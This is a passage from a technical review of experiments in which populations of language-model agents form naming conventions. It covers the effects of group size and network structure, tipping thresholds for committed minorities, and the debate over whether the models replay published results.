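For every model and word pair, the strong convention wins more often as the group grows. Above some size, which varies widely, it wins every run that ends in agreement. Llama-3.1 populations choosing between "short" and "tall" settle on the same word every time even with only two agents, while Qwen QwQ-32B populations choosing between "Black" and "White" remain somewhat unpredictable up to about 10,000 agents.

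Group size can also affect which word is favoured. Llama-3.1 agents with an empty memory favour "straight", and so do very small groups. From six agents upwards, "gay" wins more often. Testing only groups of four would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from testing groups of 24. In a statement, City St George's, the London university where Flint works, recommends testing a range of sizes for this reason.

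Flint and colleagues attribute the change to how quickly agreement forms. In a very small group, the first few words soon fill most of the agents' memories, so the outcome largely follows the agents' starting preference. Larger groups take longer to agree, and their agents spend more time with mixed memories, so the model's responses to those memories have more influence on the outcome.

These patterns also appeared with other memory lengths, temperatures and payoffs. When agents gave each other brief reasons for their choices, bias again emerged from neutral agents and grew with group size. Flint and colleagues have not yet established whether reversal also occurs in this version.

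### Why large groups become predictable

For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replace simulation with an equation. Such an approach is called a mean-field theory because each agent in effect plays against the population average. Let x_k be the share of agents with memory k. This share changes at the rate

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term counts agents that lose memory k because they play another game, and the double sum counts agents that acquire it. An agent with memory i meets a partner with memory j with probability x_i x_j. P_k(i, j) is the probability that the first agent then has memory k, and it is calculated from the table. For example, if the two agents say "bem" with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the first agent adds a match on "bem" to its memory with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

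A fixed point is a set of shares that no longer changes. If agents whose memories contain only one word always repeat that word, there is one fixed point where every agent's memory contains only "bem" and another where it contains only "tof". Each can have a basin of attraction, the set of starting conditions that lead to it.

A simpler game shows how this works. Suppose agents remember only the last three labels they heard and say whichever was more common. There is one exception, which is that an agent that has heard "tof" twice and "bem" once says "bem" with probability b. Until agents have heard three labels, they follow their starting preference. In a very large group, "bem" wins if its starting share is above

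(1 − 3b)/(2 − 3b)

| Value of b | Starting share "bem" needs to exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 41% |
| 0.2 | 29% |
| Above 1/3 | 0% |

When b = 0.1, "bem" always wins if agents start at 50–50, so a bias emerges from neutral agents. It still wins if they start by saying "bem" only 45% of the time, which reverses their initial preference, but "tof" wins if they start at 40%. If the policy sets the expected start at 45%, a small group can easily start below 41% by chance, but a very large group almost never will, so its outcome is predictable.

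### Stable and unstable agreement

Some agreements would not survive a small disturbance. If everyone in the simpler game says "tof" and one agent happens to hear "bem", that "bem" stays in its memory for three games, and in each one the agent says "bem" with probability b. One "bem" therefore leads to 3b more on average. Agreement on "tof" is stable if b is below 1/3, because the "bem"s die out, but unstable if b is above 1/3, because they multiply.

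For the real policies, Flint and colleagues calculate whether small disturbances grow or shrink near each fixed point. The preprint's results for the 44 combinations of model and word pair divide as follows:

| Near the two possible agreements | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Both stable | 32 |
| One stable, one unstable | 8 |
| Both unstable | 1 |
| At least one too close to call | 3 |

When both agreements are stable, the starting conditions determine which one a large population reaches. Both are stable for all eleven pairs with GPT-4o and Phi-4. With Llama-3.1, only one agreement is stable for six of the pairs, which helps explain why Llama's populations are so one-sided.

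Llama-3.1 choosing between "less" and "more" is the case where agreement on either word is unstable. When a population nearly agrees on one word, the other spreads, so large populations stay mixed. The same would happen in the simpler game if an agent that had heard either word only one time in three said it more than a third of the time.

Large Llama populations also stay mixed when the choice is between "old" and "young". Agreement on one of these words is unstable, and agreement on the other is borderline, meaning that small disturbances neither grow nor shrink at first. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the preprint gives the same classification for Llama with "husband" and "wife", and those populations do agree. Borderline cases depend on the effects of larger disturbances, which the calculation leaves out.

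Smaller mixed populations can still reach agreement by chance, but the time this takes grows very quickly with population size. When Passaro and colleagues measured it for "more" and "less", agreement took an average of about 955 population rounds with 100 agents and about 188,700 with 200.

### What socially loaded words change

Each word in a pair earns the same points, so either could serve as a convention. But unlike "Q" and "M", these words have meanings that could influence a model's choices at every stage of the game. Flint and colleagues chose meaningful words to see whether interaction changes preferences on socially important subjects.

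The meaning of the words matters less for studying how group size affects a given policy than for explaining where the policy came from. The equation uses only probabilities, so swapping the two words throughout the table would not change the result. But when "African" wins among agents that began neutral, the model may be responding to an arbitrary detail of the history, or the history may have brought out an association the model learned in training.

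The strong conventions "Mexican", "African" and "gay" all refer to minority groups in the United States. This may be because developers trained the models to avoid favouring majority groups, which affects their choices once the game is under way. This is only a guess, and it does not explain why "his" beats "her" in populations of both Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o.

A model's policy may still favour one meaningless label over another, as Llama-3.1's did with "Q" and "M", but using such labels would rule out the most obvious explanation, a difference in meaning. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint and colleagues apply the same equation, extended to include committed agents, to letters, shapes and colours as well as emotion words. A natural next step would be to store a table for random strings that have passed a strict neutrality test.

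### Putting the same agents on networks

Flint and colleagues assume that the population is well mixed. Passaro and colleagues took the same tables for the same eleven word pairs and placed the agents on networks, where they can play only with the agents they are linked to:

| Network | Links per agent |
|---|---|
| Well mixed | Linked to every other agent |
| Uneven | 8.6 on average, with a few hubs that have many more |
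| Nearly even | 4.8 on average |
| Regular | Exactly 4 |

(The averages are for 10,000 agents. Links in the last three networks are random.)

The populations had between 1,000 and 100,000 agents and could play for up to 100,000 population rounds. Passaro and colleagues ran most conditions 1,000 times and the largest populations 300 times. They used two ways of choosing a pair. The program picked either a random link, which gives hubs more games, or a random agent and then one of its neighbours.

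Excluding the two Llama word pairs that stay mixed, 42 combinations of model and word pair reached agreement in every run. In 40 of them, the same word won most runs on every network, at every group size and with both ways of pairing agents.

The two exceptions both involve GPT-4o. With "she" and "he", the winner depended on the network:

| Runs won by "he" | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents | 100,000 agents |
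|---|---|---|---|
| Well mixed | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Regular, 4 links each | 71% | 95% | 100% |

When the choice was between "tall" and "short", "tall" won at least 99.5% of well-mixed runs. "Short" won at least 94.5% of runs on the regular network and between 54% and 88% on the nearly even network. Luck cannot explain these reversals, because they become more consistent as the population grows.

Network structure had a more consistent effect on speed. For GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, agreement usually took longest on the regular network. The largest delay occurred when QwQ-32B chose between "she" and "he", which took about 12 times as long as in a well-mixed population of 10,000. When every agent had 16 links instead of four, QwQ-32B took at most 1.8 times as long as in the well-mixed population for all of its pairs. Llama-3.1 did not follow this pattern, and three of its pairs showed the reverse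 order.

### Rewiring the links before every game

A sparse network differs from a well-mixed population in two ways. Agents may have different numbers of links, and they keep meeting the same neighbours. To separate these effects, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all the links before every game, so each agent kept the same number of links but had no lasting neighbours.

Well-mixed Llama populations of 1,000 or more never agreed when choosing between "young" and "old", but every run on the regular and nearly even networks did. When the researchers kept reshuffling the links, no run agreed on either network. These populations therefore needed lasting neighbours to agree. Llama populations choosing between "African" and "White" still agreed when the links kept changing, so reshuffling does not always prevent agreement.

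For "more" and "less", the sparse regular network made agreement much faster in small populations but rarely produced it in large ones:

| Agents | Average rounds to agreement, well mixed | Average rounds to agreement, regular network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 955 | 42 |
| 200 | 188,700 | 87 |

With 1,000 agents, only 10% of runs on the regular network agreed, and with 5,000 or more none did.

The mean-field equation assumes that an agent's memory is independent of its next partner's. This is nearly true in a large well-mixed population, where two agents rarely meet twice. But neighbours who keep playing each other share part of their history, so their memories become correlated. A cluster of neighbours can then settle on a word while the wider population remains divided.

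Once different clusters have settled on different words, agents that keep the same neighbours usually take longer to agree. On the uneven network, reshuffling the links shortened the time to agreement in 31 of the 42 combinations, left it the same in eight and lengthened it in three.

Passaro and colleagues do not report a control with constantly reshuffled links for the two GPT-4o reversals. Their equations predict that a regular network with such links will behave exactly like a well-mixed population, whatever the number of links. If so, "she" and "tall" should win again when the links are reshuffled. This test would show whether keeping the same neighbours also causes these reversals. Gradually increasing the number of links would show where the winner changes.

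### How much the network decides

The 40 stable cases suggest that in large populations the model's policy usually determines the winner, at least on networks like these, but the two reversals show that the policy does not always determine it alone. Whether GPT-4o's populations favour "she" or "he" depends on how the agents are connected, even though its table is the same in every run.

But the symmetry argument about "Q" and "M" also applies on a network, so the network could not favour "he" if GPT-4o treated the two words alike for every memory. The network can change which word wins only by changing which histories are common.

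The figure of 40 out of 42 probably overstates how secure the winners are. The cases are not independent, because four of the eleven pairs concern gender and each model appears many times. Both reversals occurred among GPT-4o's eleven cases, and there were none in the other three models' 31 cases.

Stability partly explains why GPT-4o is different. A network can more easily change which word wins when agreement on either word is stable, as it is for all of GPT-4o's pairs. In both reversals, the preprint's figures also show that small disturbances die out faster near the word that wins on the regular network. But stability only helps identify where a reversal is possible, and does not predict whether it will happen. Phi-4 also has two stable agreements for every pair, yet it has no reversals. For GPT-4o, disturbances die out faster near "her" than near "his", but well-mixed populations choose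 "his" and the network does not reverse that result.

The reversals are also predictions from a stored table, and nobody has yet shown that live GPT-4o agents would behave this way on a network. A live test should be feasible because the difference is already large with 1,000 agents. The random networks in this study contain few tightly connected groups, which are common in human social networks and could have stronger effects.

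### Live models with arbitrary labels

*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* tests such groups with 16 live Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, placed on eight networks where each agent has three neighbours. Four of the networks are well connected throughout, and four have longer paths or tighter clusters. The agents chose from ten arbitrary letters and showed no significant preference among them in 2,000 choices made with an empty memory (p ≈ 0.83).

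After 100 population rounds, clustered networks still had more letters in use on average than well-connected ones, although neighbours usually used the same letter. Agents with longer memories also kept more letters in use. With a memory of ten games, clustered groups settled about three times as fast as well-connected groups, but often on several local conventions instead of one. With a memory of two games, clustered groups took more than twice as long as well-connected groups. Changing the memory length changes the prompt and therefore the agents' policy, but the policy stays fixed when networks are compared at the same memory length.

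These groups stayed divided more often than Passaro and colleagues' populations, which nearly always agreed. Clustering may be one reason, but the live agents also had ten labels instead of two and far less time. The study measures how many letters survive and how fast groups settle, so it provides evidence on whether a network prevents agreement but not on whether it changes which letter wins.

Saab and Abdallah let the network change during the game. Ten agents chose among ten made-up labels, and the program paired agents only if their label preferences in the previous round were similar. In mixed populations of four models, 21 of 189 runs ended in agreement. To find out why so few did, they kept the same agents playing in each round but matched them at random, which raised the number to 31. When they also spread the games more evenly among the agents, it rose to 78.

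They then tested whether the models' default label preferences were keeping the groups apart. They subtracted these preferences before measuring how similar two agents were, but the agents did not reach agreement in any of the 189 runs. This shows that the defaults were not the only obstacle, but not how agents without them would behave, because the subtraction changed only how agents were paired and the defaults still influenced which labels they chose. The subtraction also reduced the number of games per round.

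Populations of only Qwen2.5-32B agents provide a cleaner comparison, because all the agents shared the same defaults and played in every round. When agents remembered past games, none of the 126 runs with similarity-based pairing reached full agreement. With each of the other pairing methods, including random pairing, all 18 runs reached it. Even here, the network depends on the policy, because the agents' label preferences determine whom they meet next.

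## Testing whether a committed minority can overturn a convention

Once a population has settled on a label, researchers can test how firmly the convention holds by adding agents that always say a different label. These agents are called a committed minority, and the smallest share of the population they need to make up to overturn the convention is called the critical mass. A low critical mass might mean that the other agents are easily influenced, or that they already leaned towards the new label.

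### A threshold near 10% in the minimal game

In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) studied the minimal naming game with two words, A and B. A share p of the agents is committed to A, and all the others start with only B on their lists. Committed agents speak and listen as usual, but their lists never change.

In a very large population, the share of agents with only B, written n_B, changes at the rate

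dn_B/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_AB n_B − p n_B

Here n_A is the share of uncommitted agents with only A, and n_AB is the share with both words. The first term counts agents that learn A from uncommitted agents with only A, and the last counts those that learn it from committed agents. The two middle terms together give the net number of agents that return to having only B.

If p is small, enough agents return to B to balance the losses, and the population stays mixed. Above a p of about 9.8%, no such balance exists and A takes over. Just below this threshold, about 65% of all agents still have only B, but just above it, eventually none do.

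A finite population eventually agrees on A even when the committed minority is below the threshold, because agreement on A is the only state the population can never leave. But below the threshold, the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of agents, while above it the time grows only logarithmically.

The 10% threshold also depends on the game's rules. If only the hearer updates its list after a success, the threshold falls to about 7%, according to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015). *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) gives a range of 10% to 40% for populations whose members vary in how committed they are. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, added two adjustable parameters to the game and still found a threshold.

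### A threshold near 25% in people

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. As in the earlier human experiment, randomly paired players typed a name for a pictured face. Each player earned $0.10 if the names matched and lost $0.10 if they didn't.

Each group first played until it had settled on a name. A minority of players, who worked for the experimenters, then all began typing the same alternative name and kept typing it until the end. The other players could not tell who they were. The experimenters counted the minority as successful if more than half of the other players adopted its name.

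The committed minority failed in the five groups where it made up at most 21% of the players. On average, only 6% of the other players in those groups were using the new name by the last round. The minority succeeded in the five groups where it made up at least 25%. In one matched pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more committed player than the minority that failed.

The researchers could explain this with a simple rule, in which each player says the name they heard most often in their last 12 games. The rule predicted about 80% of the players' choices, and simulated populations of 1,000 or more agents that followed it had a threshold of about 24%. When the agents remembered 100 games instead of 12, the threshold rose to about 40%.

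Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% figure is not universal. They chose alternative names that had often become conventions in earlier experiments, so that each alternative would be comparable to the established name. But each group faced only one challenge, so we cannot tell from the results whether the two names were equally hard to displace.

In simulations reported in the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), a minority of less than 10% was enough to overturn the convention when agents valued the new name twice as much as the old one.

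### The test with language models

Ashery and colleagues adapted this test to their populations with "Q" and "M". They filled every agent's memory with matches on one letter instead of waiting for a convention to form, then made some of the agents say the other letter in every game. They counted the convention as overturned if at least 95% of the last 3N games were matches, and for most models this had to happen within 30 population rounds.

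The researchers ran the test in both directions. "M" is the strong convention, the one these populations usually settle on, and "Q" is the weak one.

| Model | Agents | Memory (H) | Committed agents needed to replace "M" | Committed agents needed to replace "Q" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 3 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 5 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
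| Llama-2-70b | 24 | 5 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Ashery and colleagues summarise these results as a range from 2% to 67%, but the two ends are not comparable because the 2% is for replacing the weak convention and the 67% is for replacing the strong one. The 2% also comes from Llama-3, which they tested with twice as many agents, a shorter memory and three runs per condition instead of ten. The time limit differed too, because they first found the smallest group that could replace "Q", then tested "M" over the same length of time.

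Memory length alone can make a large difference to the threshold. If agents in a very large population say whichever label they have heard most often, the threshold is about 11% when they remember three labels and 16.5% when they remember five.

In a population of 48, meeting the 95% criterion does not by itself show that a single committed agent overturned the convention. That agent takes part in only one game in 24, so about 96% of games would still be matches if every other agent kept saying "Q". Ashery and colleagues also tracked how often agents said the new letter, which distinguishes a real change from a failed challenge.

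When every Llama-3.1 agent began with a memory full of "Q", the population switched to "M" without any committed agents, so the result for "Q" is not really a critical mass. The switch also raises doubts about calling "M" a convention in Lewis's sense. His definition requires that agents would have followed the alternative if the others had, but these agents abandoned "Q" even though all the others had been saying it.

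### Why researchers need to test both directions

The earlier game in which agents follow the majority of the last three labels they heard also shows how a preference affects critical mass. If a share C of agents is committed to "bem" and a share y of all the labels spoken is "bem", the population is in a steady state when

y = C + (1 − C)(3y² − 2y³)

The expression in the second brackets is the probability that at least two of an agent's three labels are "bem". For small C, the equation has a solution where "tof" remains the more common label. This solution disappears when C exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. Because the agents treat the labels alike, the threshold is the same for a minority committed to "tof" when the convention is "bem".

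Now suppose that agents lean towards "bem", so that an agent that has heard "tof" twice and "bem" once still says "bem" with probability b. The two thresholds move apart:

| Value of b | Committed share needed to replace "tof" with "bem" | Committed share needed to replace "bem" with "tof" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 12.8% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 15.2% |
| 1/3 | 0% | 20.0% |

A researcher who tested only the first direction at b = 0.2 would find a threshold of 2.8% and might conclude that these agents are extremely easy to influence. Testing only the second direction would suggest they are harder to influence than agents with no preference. The gap between the two thresholds shows the preference. Their average stays between 9% and 11% in all four rows, so in this game the average is a better measure of how readily agents follow one another than either threshold alone.

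By the same rough measure, Llama-3.1 and Claude both have an average threshold of 21%, and they differ mainly in Llama-3.1's preference for "M". This comparison is only suggestive, because a threshold cannot fall below zero however strong the preference is. Claude's thresholds are equal for the two letters, which fits with there being only weak evidence that its populations favour either one. But each agent is about 4% of a population of 24, so the test could miss a small difference between the thresholds.

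Larger simulations show the same asymmetry. Passaro and colleagues measured thresholds in populations of 10,000, using the stored policies and socially loaded word pairs from the study of group size. In well-mixed populations, the strong convention was harder to displace for 34 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, the weak convention was harder to displace for six, and four were ties. A word's chance of winning from empty memories therefore doesn't perfectly predict how well it holds once memories are full of it.

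The size of the gap depended on the model. For Phi-4, the median threshold was 28.8% for displacing the strong convention and 26.2% for the weak one. For Llama-3.1, the medians were 23.7% and 0.2%, even after Passaro and colleagues excluded the cases where the weak convention collapsed by itself.

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint and colleagues found that the size of the committed minority needed to overturn a convention depends on both the old label and the new one. In populations based on a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% could replace one emotion word with another, while the reverse change needed more than 63%. For another pair, the thresholds were 21% and 29%. A preference measured with one pair of labels therefore may not apply to another pair, even if the pairs share a label.

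Some pairs had no usable threshold. Agents abandoned one convention spontaneously, and no committed group of any size could restore it. With some pairs, agents in populations of a small Llama model abandoned either convention without settling on the other. Thresholds also changed with population size before levelling off in large populations, which is another reason not to compare thresholds from Llama-3's populations of 48 agents directly with those from the other models' populations of 24.

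### How switching after a mismatch produces tipping

Even equal thresholds do not show that agents are reasoning about the group or considering a minority's case. After one game, Llama-3.1 nearly always keeps its letter if it matched its partner's and switches to the partner's letter if it didn't. Agents could be following this rule every time, whatever else is in their memory.

When two uncommitted agents use different letters, they swap, so the number of agents using each letter stays the same. When a committed agent meets an agent that uses the old letter, only the other agent switches, so one fewer agent uses the old letter. Later swaps only pass the old letter between agents and never increase the number using it. A single committed agent will therefore convert the whole population.

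In a population of 24, this takes about 43 population rounds on average with one committed agent, 21 with two and eight with five. If the experiment were limited to 30 rounds, two committed agents would usually succeed and one would usually fail. An experimenter would then report a critical mass of about 8%, even though the rule has no threshold and the apparent threshold is a result of the time limit.

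Llama-3.1 cannot be following this rule exactly, because it took ten committed agents to replace "M". Its high switching rate comes from agents that had played only one game, and agents with a memory full of matches on "M" are evidently slower to switch. Researchers could measure how much slower by testing the model's response to each mix of old matches and new mismatches. They could then calculate a threshold from a single model's responses and check whether the population does anything those responses don't predict.

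*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping and Convergence* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) reports a similar effect of time in a simulation without language models. Each ordinary agent adopts whichever behaviour has been more common among its neighbours over recent steps, while committed agents can move around the network. In many configurations, the committed agents always won if the simulation ran for long enough, so the researchers also measured how long a takeover took. The same measurement would be useful in experiments with language models.

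### Thresholds in SILICA

Bin Tareaf tested committed minorities of between 10% and 40% in SILICA's naming game. The threshold here is the smallest tested share that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs:

| Threshold | Models |
|---|---|
| 20% | Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-14B |
| 30% | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B |
| 40% | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3-mini |
| Above 40% | Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B |
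| No convention to overturn | Qwen1.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B |

Bin Tareaf did not run the test on R1-Distill. None of the seven measured thresholds falls in the human range of 21% to 25%, but they are only rough estimates because the test used few minority sizes. Larger models did not consistently have higher or lower thresholds. Within the Qwen3 family, the 14-billion-parameter model had a higher threshold than both the smaller and the larger ones.

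Label preference probably had a large effect on these thresholds. In at least five models, the committed minority had to displace the first name in the list, which agents had favoured from the start. Counting unreadable replies as that name would also have helped keep it in place. SILICA did not report thresholds for the opposite direction, so we cannot separate the effect of this preference from agents' reluctance to abandon any established name.

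In one run that Bin Tareaf describes, six committed agents took over a population of 24 Qwen3-32B agents in 162 games. Bin Tareaf attributes the takeover to mismatches, each of which gives an uncommitted agent an occasion to switch. If agents always switched after a mismatch, the takeover would take about 161 games on average. The close match may be a coincidence, because this is a single run that Bin Tareaf chose as an illustration. The model's 20% threshold also suggests that its agents do not always switch, since smaller groups would otherwise eventually succeed.

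### The network and the position of committed agents

All these experiments with live models used well-mixed populations, where every agent has the same chance of meeting a committed one. On a network, some agents meet committed agents often and others never meet them directly. Passaro and colleagues found that the critical mass for the same model and word pair could change considerably with the network and the committed agents' positions in it. The network's effect also differed between models, and for some it depended on which word was already established.

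A low threshold on one network or in one direction therefore does not show that a model is easily influenced in general. To compare how readily two models change conventions, researchers would need to use the same network, placement of committed agents, population size, memory length and time limit for both, and test each pair of labels in both directions.

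## Checking whether the models are replaying experiments they have read about

Language models may agree on a label because they have read that groups in such games agree. Barrie and Törnberg raised this objection to Ashery and colleagues' experiment in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* in May 2025, the same month a journal published the experiment. Data leakage means testing a model on material it saw in training, which here would be the scientific literature on how such games turn out.

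General advice about coordination problems could be enough for the objection to hold, even if the model hasn't memorised any particular paper, since every copy of the model would follow the same strategy. An observer would see the same choices as if the agents had worked out how to coordinate during the game, which is what "observationally equivalent" means in the title. Barrie and Törnberg expect that even replacing the labels with unusual characters would not hide the game's structure.

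### Asking the models what game they are playing

To find out whether models recognise the game, Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 of them the rules from Ashery and colleagues' prompt, without any history of play, and asked three questions. Each model answered ten times, for a total of 140 answers. GPT-4.1 scored the answers and quoted a passage to support each score, and the researchers checked the scores against these passages.

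| Question | Answer they looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does this resemble a model or theory in social science? | A coordination game | Most models gave it |
| What is the best move after a success? | Repeat the same choice | Most models gave it |
| How will the game converge globally? | On a single outcome | Fewer models gave it, but many did |

In the printed example, GPT-4.1 identified a coordination game and connected it with the formation of social conventions. It advised repeating a successful choice and predicted that the players would "lock in" to it. It did not use the term "naming game".

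The 14 models included Llama-3-70B and a later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not the other two models in Ashery and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2-70b and Llama-3.1-70B.

These answers show that many models have relevant knowledge, but not that they use it when they choose a letter. The first question directs the model to social science, and the third is worded as if the game will converge. The best move after a success also follows from the payoffs, so a model could work it out without reading about such games. Barrie and Törnberg didn't ask the same questions about a different game, which would have shown how readily models name a theory and predict convergence for any set of rules. In the experiment, the model has to give its letter at once, without discussing game theory first.

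### Whether the program removes losing labels

Barrie and Törnberg also object that the experiment's code makes agreement trivial. They point to a line that deletes an agent's other words after a match, as in the minimal naming game, and conclude that the agent must pick the same word again.

But the language models never receive a shortened list. In every game, Ashery and colleagues' prompt lists the whole name pool in a new random order, along with the agent's last few games. Their supplement mentions deleting words only when describing the minimal naming game, a theoretical model they ran for comparison. According to the README in their code repository, the file Barrie and Törnberg cite generates the data for that model.

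The results also rule out pruning, in which a match removes the other letters from an agent's options. When every Llama-3.1 agent began with a memory full of matches on "Q", the population still switched to "M", which pruning would have made impossible. The model does usually choose to repeat a letter that has just matched, but the program doesn't force it to.

Ashery and colleagues do not make this point in *Reply to “Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage”*, which they posted in June 2025. They describe the rule as agents keeping the last label they matched on, and defend it as a standard part of the game. This description fits the minimal game better than it fits their own prompts. But they are right that a rule treating all labels alike cannot explain why one label wins more often than another.

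### Whether the models expect a population

Ashery and colleagues' first argument against data leakage is that the models respond as if they had only one partner. In GPT-4.1's answer about global convergence, "globally" seems to mean between the two players. To check this, Ashery and colleagues asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against one player or a population. All 40 answers described a two-player game. Since most naming-game studies involve large populations, they conclude that the models are probably not drawing on that literature.

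The prompt describes a game between Player 1 and Player 2, so the answers mainly show that the models interpreted the prompt correctly. The answers are good evidence that the models aren't recalling that populations reach consensus and acting to produce it. But a model could still use a two-player strategy from its training data with each partner in turn.

Like Barrie and Törnberg, Ashery and colleagues asked the models only about the rules. During the game, an agent may see its supposed partner change letters for no apparent reason. Some of Centola and Baronchelli's volunteers guessed while playing that their partner had changed, and a model might do the same. Asking again after several games would show whether it does.

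### Why locking in does not settle the question

The *Reply* next argues that the strategy the models recommend would prevent global agreement. Different pairs first match on different letters, so if every agent then kept its first successful letter for good, the population would stay divided. The actual populations reached agreement, so the agents cannot have been following this strategy rigidly.

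This rules out permanent locking in, but GPT-4.1's advice was about a partner who also keeps the successful letter. Barrie and Törnberg didn't ask what to do after a mismatch, and the answer matters a great deal:

- **Switch to the partner's letter.** Two mismatched agents simply swap letters, so a divided population stays divided.
- **Choose the letter that partners have said most often in recent games.** A letter that gets ahead tends to stay ahead, and the population can agree.

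The second rule is standard in game theory, and it predicted most of the players' choices in Centola and colleagues' experiment. It is reasonable for an agent that appears to have only one partner, and it can produce agreement across a population that the agent has no information about. A remembered strategy could therefore explain why the group agrees.

The same rule weakens the argument from committed minorities. Ashery and colleagues say that agents following a script would ignore the minority and keep the established label. That is true if the script specifies the label, but an agent that chooses whichever letter its partners have said most often will switch letters once it has met enough committed agents. A committed minority can therefore succeed even when every other agent follows a familiar rule.

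### What recognition cannot explain

An agent that knows the rules of a coordination game still can't tell which of several equally good letters the group will settle on. Ashery and colleagues chose the naming game partly for this reason. The ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects, has a well-known human result that models could copy. When they informally tested models on that game in early 2024, most said they had based their choices on the existing literature.

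The favourite letters also differ between models, and the winning letter can vary between runs of the same model. If the models were all reproducing the same published result, they should favour the same letter. Their training data could not have included a published result showing that "M" beats "Q", because all four models came out before Ashery and colleagues first posted their study in October 2024.

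Llama-3.1's switch from "Q" to "M" is the best evidence in the reply that the agents were not just following textbook advice, which would have been to keep "Q" because every game in their memories had succeeded with it. Flint and colleagues later found that the favoured word can change with group size. Remembering which word won in an earlier experiment could not produce this change, because the prompt doesn't include the number of agents.

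However, these results rule out only one source of knowledge from training. The preference for "M" after some histories may come from patterns in training text that have nothing to do with naming games. The *Reply* argues that collective bias is hard to reduce to data leakage or fixed biases in the training data, but training can also give a model a preference that changes with its memory. Data leakage could still explain why the group agrees, even though it poorly explains which label wins.

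Ashery and colleagues also point out that a model may recognise a game and still take the prompt literally. They add that models playing the prisoner's dilemma do not behave like typical humans, perfectly rational agents or players who know the game's usual lesson. This shows that models don't always copy published results, but it is indirect evidence about the naming game, where matching is an obvious way to earn points.

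### What "emergent" means to each side

The two sides also disagree about what needs explaining. Ashery and colleagues call a convention emergent if it arises from local interactions without a central authority. By that definition, a convention can be emergent no matter where the agents learned their strategy. Drivers who learned at school that it helps to match other drivers could still settle on one side of the road without anyone choosing it for them.

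Barrie and Törnberg want to know whether language models organise themselves in ways similar to human populations. A simulation that repeats published findings cannot provide independent support for them, so it matters where the models' strategy comes from. Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge that human participants present a similar problem, since economics students play economic games differently from other people.

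Ashery and colleagues state that they are studying populations of AI agents, not using them as stand-ins for people. If so, a remembered strategy is part of how these agents behave. But relying on remembered strategies still affects how far the results generalise, because agents that do so may coordinate well in a familiar game but badly in one nobody has written about.

### Rewarding mismatches

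Several tests could help to separate replay from other explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts:

| Test | Agents replay the usual result | Agents respond to the payoffs | Agents repeat a favourite or frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward mismatches | They still agree | They stop agreeing | They still agree |
| Invent a game with a different best outcome | They produce the usual outcome | They move towards the new one | They produce the usual outcome |
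| Name the experiment in the prompt | They agree faster or more often | Little change | Little change |
| Remove the literature from training | They agree more slowly or less often | Little change | Little change |

Bin Tareaf ran the first test in SILICA's naming game. Conventions still formed when the payoffs rewarded mismatches, although the main article gives no figures. This suggests that the agents were responding to something other than the payoffs, because agents that respond to payoffs should stop matching when matching is no longer rewarded. Bin Tareaf instead counts the result as evidence that convention formation is robust.

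The agents need not have matched because they remembered an experiment. All agents saw the names in the same order in this test, and many of SILICA's models tend to choose the first name listed. Agents that did so would match whatever the payoffs were. Rewarding mismatches while giving each agent its own shuffled list would remove this explanation.

SILICA classes a model as following the payoffs if at least 70% of its decisions fit them, and as following the remembered script if at most 30% do. But agents choosing at random from ten names would mismatch in 90% of games. If mismatches were counted as fitting the payoffs, these agents would pass the 70% threshold without having understood the payoffs.

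SILICA's version of the ultimatum game shows how a more precise test can work. A responder normally gets nothing for rejecting an offer, yet people often reject offers below about a third of the total. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that rejecting always earned the responder 40 points out of 100. A responder that follows the new payoffs should reject 33 or 37 points, whereas one that follows the human pattern should accept. In the original design, each model responded to offers that the same model had proposed, and most models never faced an offer in this range. Bin Tareaf therefore presented every model with the same fixed set:

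| Model | Response when rejecting earned 40 points | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | Rejected offers up to 37 and accepted 40 or more | It followed the new payoffs |
| Qwen3-32B | Rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37 | It used the human threshold |
| Qwen3-8B | Accepted every offer | It did not respond to the change |

Qwen3-32B had no clear threshold in the ordinary game, so the change in payoffs seems to have led it to show a human pattern that no longer made sense. Something similar happened in the prisoner's dilemma, where people often defect in the last round. In a version where cooperating always gave the higher payoff, Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds.

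Researchers could apply the same method to naming games by giving a single model fixed histories under both sets of payoffs. If its partner has said "Q" in four of the last five games, the model should tend to choose "Q" when matches are rewarded and "M" when mismatches are rewarded. A model that chooses "Q" in both cases is not responding to the payoffs. Swapping the letters throughout would then show whether it prefers "Q" or repeats whichever letter is most common in its memory.

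### Testing recognition separately from play

Bin Tareaf asked models whether they could identify each experiment from its instructions. This was done in a separate session, because asking about the experiment in the same conversation can change how a model plays. The models' answers did not predict any of the behavioural results.

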